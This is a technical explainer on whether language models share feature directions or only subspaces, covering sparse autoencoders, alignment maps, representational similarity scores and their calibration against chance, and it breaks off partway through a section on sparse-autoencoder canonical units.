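# Shared directions and shared subspaces across language models

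## What would it mean for two models to share a direction, or only a subspace?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns each piece into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They mostly study one model at a time. Whether their results hold for the next model depends on how far separately trained models represent the same things in the same way. The optimistic view, called the universality hypothesis, is that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts, as Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) put it in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

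Two models described as "similar" might share directions or only a subspace. For example, each model might have an internal direction for French text, and the two directions might correspond. Or both models might hold the same information in the same broad region of their internal spaces but divide it differently, so that no single direction in one has a counterpart in the other. A researcher could reuse a catalogue of one model's directions entry by entry for the other only if the directions correspond.

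### Hidden states, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and after each layer has a hidden state for each token. The hidden state is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with several hundred entries in small models and many thousands in large ones. Researchers usually read it from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. One can picture the hidden state as a point in a space with one axis per entry.

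A direction is a single line through this space, given by a unit vector (a vector of length one). The dot product w·h, also called the projection of h onto w, measures how far a hidden state h points along a unit vector w. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two unit vectors, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, such as a plane inside a larger space. The dispute over shared representations depends largely on the fact that many different pairs of directions span the same plane.

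A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … The linear representation hypothesis is the view that language models work roughly this way, and most methods for comparing models assume it in some form.

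The sum can have more terms than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. Only m mutually perpendicular directions fit into m dimensions, so with more features than that, some directions overlap and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This overlap causes little interference when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when all five were active most of the time, and more when they were rarely active. In larger spaces the overlaps can be slight. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical bound that requires only that some pair among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of at least about 0.035.

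Researchers find directions in several ways. A probe is a direction that detects a concept. To build one for French, researchers collect hidden states for French and non-French passages, look for the direction that best separates them, and flag new text whose projection onto it is high. A steering vector is a direction added to the hidden state while the model runs to change its behavior, such as making it answer in French. Both methods start from a concept the researcher already has in mind.

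A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labelled examples, to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), it computes activations z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero, then the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, in some versions with an added penalty that keeps z sparse. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Its direction is a column of W_dec, and its activation on a token is the corresponding entry of z. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this family of methods as the most popular unsupervised way to decompose a model.

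Shi and colleagues call a feature accessible if some decoder recovers its value, and identified only if a method recovers its direction, so a method can read a feature accurately without recovering its direction. A probe that detects French in two models shows that the information is accessible in both, but not that their directions for it match.

### Why the comparison needs a map

The cosine between two directions is defined only if they have the same number of entries. A French direction from a model whose hidden states have 768 entries therefore can't be compared directly with one from a model whose hidden states have 4,096. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* reports steering vectors that work in a second model of the same family despite different dimensions, but the vectors must first be translated from one model's space to the other's.

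Even when A and B have the same width, the seventeenth entry in A has no particular relation to the seventeenth entry in B. Every part of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a weight matrix. Applying an invertible matrix to the stream and building its inverse into the weights therefore gives a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this with random rotations on a trained transformer whose normalisation step they had modified to be unaffected by rotation. The model's prediction error changed by far less than it does from one training run to the next. They also found that trained coordinates are not wholly arbitrary, since a few carry extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales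 each coordinate separately. That makes some axes special within one model, but gives no reason for the same axis to mean the same thing in another.

So the researcher first looks for a map between the models. They run both models on the same texts, collect pairs of hidden states, and look for a matrix M that makes Mh_A as close as possible to h_B. The result depends on which matrices are allowed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the usual families of matrices in a hierarchy, where each family below contains the one above it.

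| Map | What it may do | Free numbers at width 4,096 | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the units (single coordinates) | None, only a choice of order | Each unit's activity; all lengths and angles |
| Rotation | Turn or reflect the whole space | 8,386,560 | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Invertible linear map | Also stretch and shear | 16,777,216 | The dimension of every subspace; whatever a linear probe can read |

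A permutation is the natural choice where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, since this ties the computation to the axes. Shi and colleagues illustrate what a rotation adds using two features, each on its own neuron. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features stay perpendicular and no information is lost. The best-fitting rotation between two sets of hidden states is called the orthogonal Procrustes map.

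A general linear map can change the angle between two features. For example, a map that leaves (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6) turns two perpendicular features into a pair with a cosine of 0.8. Under a map M, a steering vector v becomes Mv, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to give the same reading on the mapped hidden state. For a rotation, the inverse transpose is M itself, so probes and steering vectors transform the same way. Researchers often add a constant offset, which makes the map affine, and fit it by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This also works between models of different widths, though the map then can't be invertible.

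Researchers disagree about which maps between two models' hidden states a comparison should allow. The argument for allowing any invertible linear map is that the next layer's weights could undo it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a comparison should not ignore stretching, because training is sensitive to it and the relative size of directions is consistent across networks. They also prove that a similarity score which ignores invertible linear maps is useless when the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, because any two sets of linearly independent hidden states then get the same score. With 4,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, for example, some invertible linear map will turn one model's hidden states exactly into noise, or noise into the other model's hidden states. A fit is therefore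 informative only if there are many more texts than dimensions and it is tested on texts that were not used for fitting.

### One subspace, two sets of features

Suppose that the researcher has a good map, so that each text gives nearly the same vector in A as in B after mapping. Consider a three-dimensional subspace of the common space. Model A has three features along its axes, say French, legal language and questions. Model B has features along

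b₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, b₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3 and b₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Each of these vectors has length one, since 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and they are mutually perpendicular. For example, b₁·b₂ = (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. The vectors therefore span the same three-dimensional space as A's features, so a comparison of subspaces gives a perfect score.

Because A's features are the axes, the cosine between one of A's features and one of B's is an entry of B's vector, either 2/3 or −1/3. Gerasimov and colleagues count two SAE latents as the same when their cosine is at least 0.7, so none of the nine pairs counts as a match.

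A French passage that is neither legal nor a question has the hidden state (1, 0, 0). On this passage, A's feature activations are 1, 0 and 0, and B's are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. B's features preserve the full hidden state, since (2/3)b₁ + (2/3)b₂ − (1/3)b₃ equals (1, 0, 0). But B has no feature for French. Its first feature, for example, rises with French and with legal language and falls with questions. The activations therefore differ between the models, as the directions do. If the three properties vary independently and by equal amounts, A's French feature has a correlation of only 0.67 with its closest match in B.

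Using only three dimensions makes both results look more extreme than they are. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so 0.67 would be strong evidence of a relation, but a threshold of 0.7 would discard it. The agreement between the subspaces is meaningful only because three dimensions are a small fraction of 768. If each model's features span the whole space, as features in superposition generally do together, the subspaces agree trivially. Gerasimov and colleagues report a pattern like the one in this example for SAEs that differ only in seed, the random starting point of a training run.

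### Fitting the map without the direction

Suppose the researcher is unhappy with this result and chooses another map that sends b₁, b₂ and b₃ to A's first, second and third axes, respectively. This map is a reflection, which counts as a rotation in the broad sense. Every cosine between partners is now 1, although the models and the data haven't changed.

This trick always works because an invertible linear map on d dimensions can send any d independent directions to any other d independent directions, whatever the angles between them. For a single pair of directions, a rotation is enough. A perfect cosine after alignment is therefore no evidence of a shared direction if the researcher used the directions to choose the alignment. In this example, the new map misaligns the hidden states. It sends B's state for the French passage to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), while A's state for the same passage is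 (1, 0, 0).

The claim that two models share a direction therefore has content only if the researcher tests it in one of two ways. The first is to fit the map between the models on paired hidden states from ordinary text, without using the direction, and only then carry the direction across. The second is to find the direction independently in each model and compare the two by a standard that nobody tuned to make them agree, such as the texts on which each is active. In the first kind of test, the researcher compares the effect of the carried direction with that of the native direction, which was found in the model under test. Recovery is the share of the native direction's effect that the carried direction reproduces. If a native steering vector raises the rate of French answers by 50 percentage points and the carried one raises it by 40, recovery is 80%.

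Superposition makes it harder to pass the test just by choosing a convenient linear map. We can choose a map that sends roughly as many directions as there are dimensions to any targets we like. If a model has ten times as many features as dimensions, that choice determines where the other nine tenths or so land, and whether they land on features of the other model is an empirical question.

Even an honestly fitted map, if it fits the hidden states well, carries over every direction in the shared subspace, including arbitrary mixtures. In the example, A's French direction would detect French perfectly in model B, even though B has no French feature. High recovery is therefore good evidence that both models hold the information in linearly related form, but it doesn't show that B represents French as a single feature. Showing that requires evidence from B alone, such as an SAE latent that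 picks out French without any help from A.

### Three claims and what they predict

The strongest claim is that models have the same directions. If they do, a map fitted on ordinary text should take each feature of one model to a matching feature of the other, and matching features that were found independently in each model should have cosines near 1 after mapping. If the map is a rotation, the angles between features should also agree. For example, if the French and Spanish directions have a cosine of 0.4 in model A, they should have a cosine of about 0.4 in model B.

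A weaker claim is that the models' features match by activation, so that for each feature in A, some feature in B responds to the same texts, whatever its direction. This can be tested by running both models on a shared set of texts and correlating the activations of each pair of features, without a map between the models. The claim can hold even when the claim about directions fails. For example, two models could represent the same five features in a plane but arrange their directions differently, and there may be no linear map that takes all five directions in A to their counterparts in B.

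This is close to what "universality" first meant in interpretability. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image networks of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative. They also pointed out that correlated features can still differ in important ways. For example, a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies may respond to mostly the same pictures. Likewise, a high correlation on ordinary prose is weak evidence that two features represent the same property unless the sample includes text that has one candidate property but not the other.

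The weakest claim is that models share only subspaces. Groups of features in each model together span the same subspace, but the axes within it differ between models, and perhaps between training runs. The subspaces should then agree well, while individual features match poorly. Some research is designed to compare only subspaces. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) extract from each of 50 language models the small subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers on a benchmark, then compare these subspaces with a measure that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. This measure can be high whether or not the models use the same directions within the subspace.

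If two models share directions, they also share the subspace those directions span, so evidence of a shared subspace never counts against shared directions. To tell the two claims apart, researchers can try to match individual features within subspaces that are known to agree. The result may vary by feature, with some sharing a direction and others only a subspace.

### The distinction in image networks

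The first systematic study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), found mixed results. The team trained four image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet and differing only in seed. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The team then correlated each unit's responses across the validation images with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

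Li and colleagues suggested that networks may use different numbers of units to span the same subspace. If one network represents human faces with six filters and another with five, a one-to-one matching pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one, even though the five filters span the same subspace as the six. To look for such groups, they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Predicting a unit took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share subspaces but not the particular basis vectors.

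The evidence for that conclusion comes from the first two layers. In the three deeper layers, the prediction was poor even without any penalty. In the fifth layer, the unrestricted map had an error of 0.484, against 0.477 under the heaviest penalty, so removing the penalty did not help. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why. The many unmatched units in those layers may belong to shared subspaces that the method missed, or they may be specific to one network.

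Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these procedures with a definition. They describe a neuron by the vector of its activations over a set of inputs, and a group of neurons by the subspace that these vectors span. Two groups match exactly if they span the same subspace. They match within a tolerance ε if each neuron's vector lies no further from the other group's subspace than ε times the vector's length. They reason that the next layer only takes weighted sums, so it can get the same information from any two groups with the same span. Wang and colleagues prove that every match is a union of simple matches, which are matches that can't be built from smaller ones. If the simple matches are pairs of single neurons, the networks match neuron by neuron, while large simple matches mean that the neurons match only as groups. In the three-dimensional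 example, the only simple match joins all three of A's features to all three of B's.

The experiments used two standard families of image network, VGG and ResNet, with five seeds for each set-up. In most convolutional layers very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks almost none did. Agreement was higher near the input and the output, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the shared images and labels, but even there small simple matches were rare. These results are more negative than those of Li and colleagues, because by this measure most layers don't share even a subspace. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really learn different things or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. There is some reason to suspect the measure, because it counts each neuron as either fully matched or not matched at all. A neuron with 90% of its squared activity inside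 the other network's subspace still lies 0.32 times its own length away from that subspace, so at a tolerance of 0.3 it counts as unmatched, just like a neuron with no activity there.

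## What do similarity scores show about shared subspaces?

Most later comparisons replace all-or-nothing matching with graded scores. A researcher runs both models on the same n texts, takes one hidden state per text from a chosen layer of each model, and stacks these as the rows of two matrices, X for model A and Y for model B. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes a single score from X and Y, usually between 0 and 1. Different scores compare different aspects of the hidden states, so they differ in which maps of those states leave the score unchanged.

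### Four scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in A and a direction in B whose projections correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has used all the dimensions of one model. The score is usually the average of these correlations. An invertible linear map of either model leaves the score unchanged because the same projections are still available. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes CCA as a test of whether two representations span the same linear subspace, so CCA is the score most closely related to the claim that models share subspaces. However, it gives directions with almost no variance, which may hold only noise, as much weight as those with the most variance. The SVCCA variant (singular vector CCA) first reduces each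 model to its leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its hidden states vary most. Rotations still leave the score unchanged, but stretching can alter it by changing which components SVCCA keeps.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of A and one of B. The same number comes out if we tabulate the dot products between all pairs of texts in each model and take the cosine between the two tables. CKA is therefore high when texts with similar hidden states in A also have similar ones in B. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but stretching does not. Take a model with three independent features of equal variance, and let a second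 model differ only in that its French axis is three times as long. CCA gives 1 and CKA gives 0.70.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It tabulates how dissimilar each pair of texts is in each of two models, for example as one minus the cosine of their hidden states, and computes the rank correlation between the two tables. With cosine dissimilarity, the score stays the same if a model's hidden states are rotated, uniformly rescaled, or distorted in any way that keeps all the dissimilarities in the same order.

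Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses still less of the geometry. If N_A(i) is the set of the k texts whose hidden states lie nearest to that of text i in model A, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Any change that leaves each text with the same neighbours leaves the score unchanged. That includes rotations, uniform rescaling and many nonlinear distortions.

Since rotations leave all these scores unchanged, none of them can show that individual directions match. In the earlier example with French, legal language and questions, every score would be 1, although no feature of A had a counterpart in B. The formulas contain only hidden states, and no features at all. *Unraveling Syntax*, a 2025 paper that uses CKA to compare language models trained from different seeds, accordingly notes that it does not identify which features are shared. (Researchers also apply the scores to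 SAE features, or to the directions to which a model's output is most sensitive, and a high value then means something else.)

CKA can be high even when the shared subspace is small. Suppose two models each have 100 perpendicular directions. They share one direction, which has variance 100, and the other 99 are unrelated and have variance 1 each. With unlimited texts, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, while the average canonical correlation is 0.01. Variance is about this concentrated in some real models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that at some depths of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance, though in Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds. To limit this effect, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA.

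### The Platonic hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models, which processed 1,024 images, with language models, which processed the captions. For each image and its caption, they measured how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

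Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such evidence can't establish what the models represent, citing a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, its correlations alone don't determine whether it stands for dogs or for a mixed category of dogs and badly lit horses. Finding the same geometry in a second model doesn't resolve this ambiguity in either model. They consider the evidence compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

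We also can't infer much from this evidence about how closely two language models agree. Language models are given the same texts and often train on overlapping collections of web pages, so we would expect them to agree much more than a vision model and a language model do. Their agreement could be high without growing with model size, or it could grow with size but remain low.

### Width, depth and chance

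Gröger, Wen and Brbić raised a statistical objection to the evidence for convergence. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

To see the effect of width, suppose that the hidden states of A and B are unrelated noise, with d independent coordinates of variance 1 in each model. With a finite number of texts, the measured covariance between a coordinate of A and a coordinate of B is not exactly zero, and its square averages about 1/n. There are d² such pairs, so the squared covariances add up to about d²/n. In the denominator of CKA, similar accidental covariances within each model add to the d real variances, which gives about d + d²/n. The score is therefore

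CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

Two unrelated models with 4,096 dimensions score about 0.80 on 1,000 texts (d/n = 4.096) and about 0.04 on 100,000 texts. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

The figure of 0.80 applies when variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula, in which the chance level of CKA is the geometric mean of the two models' effective dimensions divided by n − 1. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and grows as the variance spreads out. Two models with an effective dimension of 50 would score only about 0.05 by chance on 1,000 texts. Width also affects the scores of models that do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple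 Gaussian model of this case that, with a fixed number of texts, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity.

Comparing deeper models can produce higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 scores, any of which could be high by accident. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

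They correct for this by shuffling the texts of one model, so that each hidden state in A is paired with the state for a random text in B, and computing the score again. They repeat this at least 200 times to see which scores occur by chance. If s is the raw score and τ is the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. When the score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and recompute the maximum each time, so the calibration also accounts for the choice of layers.

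Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues had. Linear CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For a similarity score based on the best-fitting rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. A version of CKA that depends mostly on nearby points showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge towards shared local neighbourhoods.

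The increase in global similarity with model size largely disappeared, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local similarity.

### A shared subspace in six language models

Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, applied the same calibration to six language models and got very high scores. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each processed 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Radwan averaged the middle-layer hidden states over each sentence's tokens and compared the top 200 principal components between models. The median calibrated score over the 15 pairs was 0.907, and the lowest was 0.834.

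Neither width nor depth explains this result. With 200 dimensions and 5,000 sentences, the formula for unrelated noise gives a score of at most about 0.04, and Radwan fixed the layer in advance. The result also held on 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, where the median score was 0.907 a quarter of the way through the models and 0.886 three quarters of the way through.

The value of 0.907 is not evidence that 200 separate directions correspond across the models. Radwan centred the hidden states but did not rescale their components to equal variance, reasoning that the coordinates of the residual stream already have a stable scale. This doesn't hold for all language models, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* found extreme values in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaching about 8,000 in the latter. Without rescaling, a few large components can dominate the score, as in the example with 100 directions.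 In an analysis by number of components, Radwan likewise describes what survives calibration in the language models as "a single dominant direction".

Averaging over tokens may also produce some of the agreement between models. If a model produces a very large hidden state on the first token of every text, this state makes up more of the average in a short sentence than in a long one. Sentence length would then appear as a prominent direction in each model, and the models would agree on it because they were given the same sentences. Comparisons with untrained models suggest that some agreement can arise this way. The median score between untrained and trained models was only 0.041, but one pair reached 0.544 even though the untrained model had learned no concepts to share. Removing the effect of sentence length before comparing the models would test this explanation.

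It is also unclear how the score was computed for language models. Radwan defines it for two sets of axes in a common coordinate system, which models of different widths don't have. The language-model figure is presumably CKA between the projections of the sentences onto each model's own components.

### How both findings can hold

Radwan presents the result as a rebuttal of the view that only local similarity survives calibration, but Radwan measured the level of similarity among language models, while Gröger and colleagues tested whether similarity between vision and language models grows with size. When Radwan compared four vision models with the six language models, the median calibrated CKA was 0.04.

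Shi, Han and colleagues propose the Lattice Representation Hypothesis as a general account of such conflicts. They treat each comparison as a criterion that a pair of models passes or fails. A criterion specifies what to compare, how much error to tolerate, how many items and neighbours to use, and how to handle layers and calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest is exact agreement on all distances. Next is agreement up to a common scale, which is enough for a perfect CKA, then agreement on the order of all distances, then agreement on each item's nearest neighbours. The criteria form a lattice, a partial order with branches, because some of them, such as those that compare neighbour sets and those that compare certain trees connecting all the items, don't imply each other.

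Two models can therefore have the same neighbours and a low CKA. This would happen, for example, if one model's distances were the squares of the other's. In practice, representations differ mostly by scatter rather than by a consistent distortion of this kind. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, allowing any increasing function between the two sets of squared distances typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight-line fit.

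The lattice account also casts doubt on the claim that global convergence disappears. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, the threshold lies near the highest chance level of any layer pair. For CKA, this is the pair whose variance spreads over the most directions, which is not necessarily the pair with the highest real score. If this chance level grows at least as fast as the real score as models get larger, calibration can remove the trend even though no pair of layers has become less similar. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real score grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. At the middle or last layer alone, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families tested. These trends are weak statistical evidence because two of the families have only three model sizes.

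One result is hard to fit into this explanation. Gröger and colleagues tested a version of CKA corrected for chance at every layer pair, and calibration still reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01. But Shi, Han and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend of a similar score by at most 0.06. The two teams measured trends differently, one across all language models and the other within each family, so global convergence between vision and language remains unresolved.

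Measured local convergence also depends on how the hidden states are processed. In the BLOOMZ family, clipping extreme values before normalising the hidden states, as Huh and colleagues did, gave a trend in neighbour overlap of 0.84 at the middle layer. Without clipping, the trend was −0.92.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items compared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so models must agree on finer distinctions. When they enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but compared with chance it rose from about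 2 times to about 14 times. The overlap hardly fell for four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in seed. These language models agree even on fine distinctions between captions, though this was a small test of one small model.

### What this means for the subspace claim

Two models can share a subspace but disagree on distances within it, as Shi, Han and colleagues showed with linear autoencoders. These networks compress their input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. As in the residual stream, later weights can undo any invertible map, so the reconstruction task alone doesn't determine the geometry of the compressed states. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely as measured by neighbours, distances or CKA, at any finite sample size. But with 4,096 or more training examples, the runs reliably shared the same subspace as measured by CCA.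 Adding a penalty on large weights made them agree on the geometry too. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that two models lack a common subspace. Trained image classifiers only partly followed the theory, since their neighbour sets agreed even without the penalty.

A high similarity score doesn't prove that there is a common subspace either. In the vision part of the study, Radwan joined the outputs of five image models into one space and found the 16 leading directions for each of eight kinds of image, such as medical scans and sketches. These directions share a coordinate system, so Radwan could compare the subspaces directly. The median similarity score between kinds of image was 0.604, but the subspaces were almost perpendicular, with a median overlap of 0.042 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. The image models' outputs are strongly correlated, so different directions can give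 similar readings on the same images. In a separate test, a classifier trained on one image model's 16 coordinates kept a median of only 57% of the native accuracy when Radwan used the best-fitting rotation to move it to another model.

Similarity scores also don't measure whether a model uses what it shares with other models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models, dividing each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct. Radwan describes its finding as convergence in the later layers that has no causal role, and responds with an experiment that removes directions from the models. Only three of the 16 leading directions in the language models had a clear interpretation: code, multilingual text and encyclopaedic text. Removing one of them harmed performance on the matching kind of text 27 to 72 times as much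 as on other text, so the models do use at least these three directions.

The scores support a limited version of the subspace claim for language models. The directions along which sentence averages vary most are closely related across six models from five developers, far beyond chance. It is still unknown whether the hundreds of weaker directions also span a common subspace, and CKA on unscaled hidden states can't be used to find out. Testing this would require either CCA on many more texts than dimensions, or a linear map fitted on some texts and tested component by component on others.

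## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice in one model?

To compare the features of two language models, researchers often train an SAE on each and look for matching latents. A poor match may mean that the models represent different features, or that SAEs divide up the same hidden states differently on every run. To tell these apart, researchers train several SAEs on a single model, changing only the seed. The latents then share one coordinate system, so researchers can take cosines between them without a map, and any disagreement comes from the SAEs.

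Agreement within one model also gives a benchmark for comparisons between models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between SAEs trained on different models is no evidence that the models differ.

### How an SAE picks one decomposition

For a hidden state h with activations z and reconstruction ĥ, SAE training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where R is a penalty on activity and α sets its weight. A dictionary might have 16,384 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write a hidden state as a weighted sum of its directions. The sparsity rule has to narrow them down.

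With an L1 penalty, R(z) = Σ|zᵢ|, and the encoder uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The penalty shrinks every activation, including those needed for reconstruction. TopK has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. A third type, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero.

These rules can select different latents even when the directions are fixed. Suppose a dictionary contains a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2, and the hidden state is (3, 1). Both 3a + b and 2a + √2c reproduce it exactly with two active latents, so TopK with k = 2 allows either. The L1 penalty is 4 for the first and about 3.41 for the second, so it favours the second. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder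 can be matched by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs with identical directions could therefore mark different features as present in the same text.

### How many features two runs share

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two dictionaries before comparing them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran it once on the decoder directions (the columns of W_dec) and once on the encoder directions (the rows of W_enc). They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

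"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares TopK SAEs trained with different random seeds on the outputs of feedforward networks, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

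Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where the latent was active with 0.87 accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

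Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger k, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when SAEs with only 15 latents were trained with five different seeds, 93.3% of the latents matched.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, measured as the average cosine between paired latents. This can't be compared with the share of pairs above a threshold. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69 and the threshold were 0.7, the average would be 0.69 but the share of matches would be zero.

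Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem on when a sparse dictionary is unique. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different combinations of k latents give the same hidden state. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly, they are the same up to order and scale. The set in the theorem has k·C(F, k)² examples, where F is the number of latents and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for SAEs of realistic size.

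### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) varies dictionary size to test whether a large enough dictionary would contain all of a model's true features. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units can't be broken into smaller ones).

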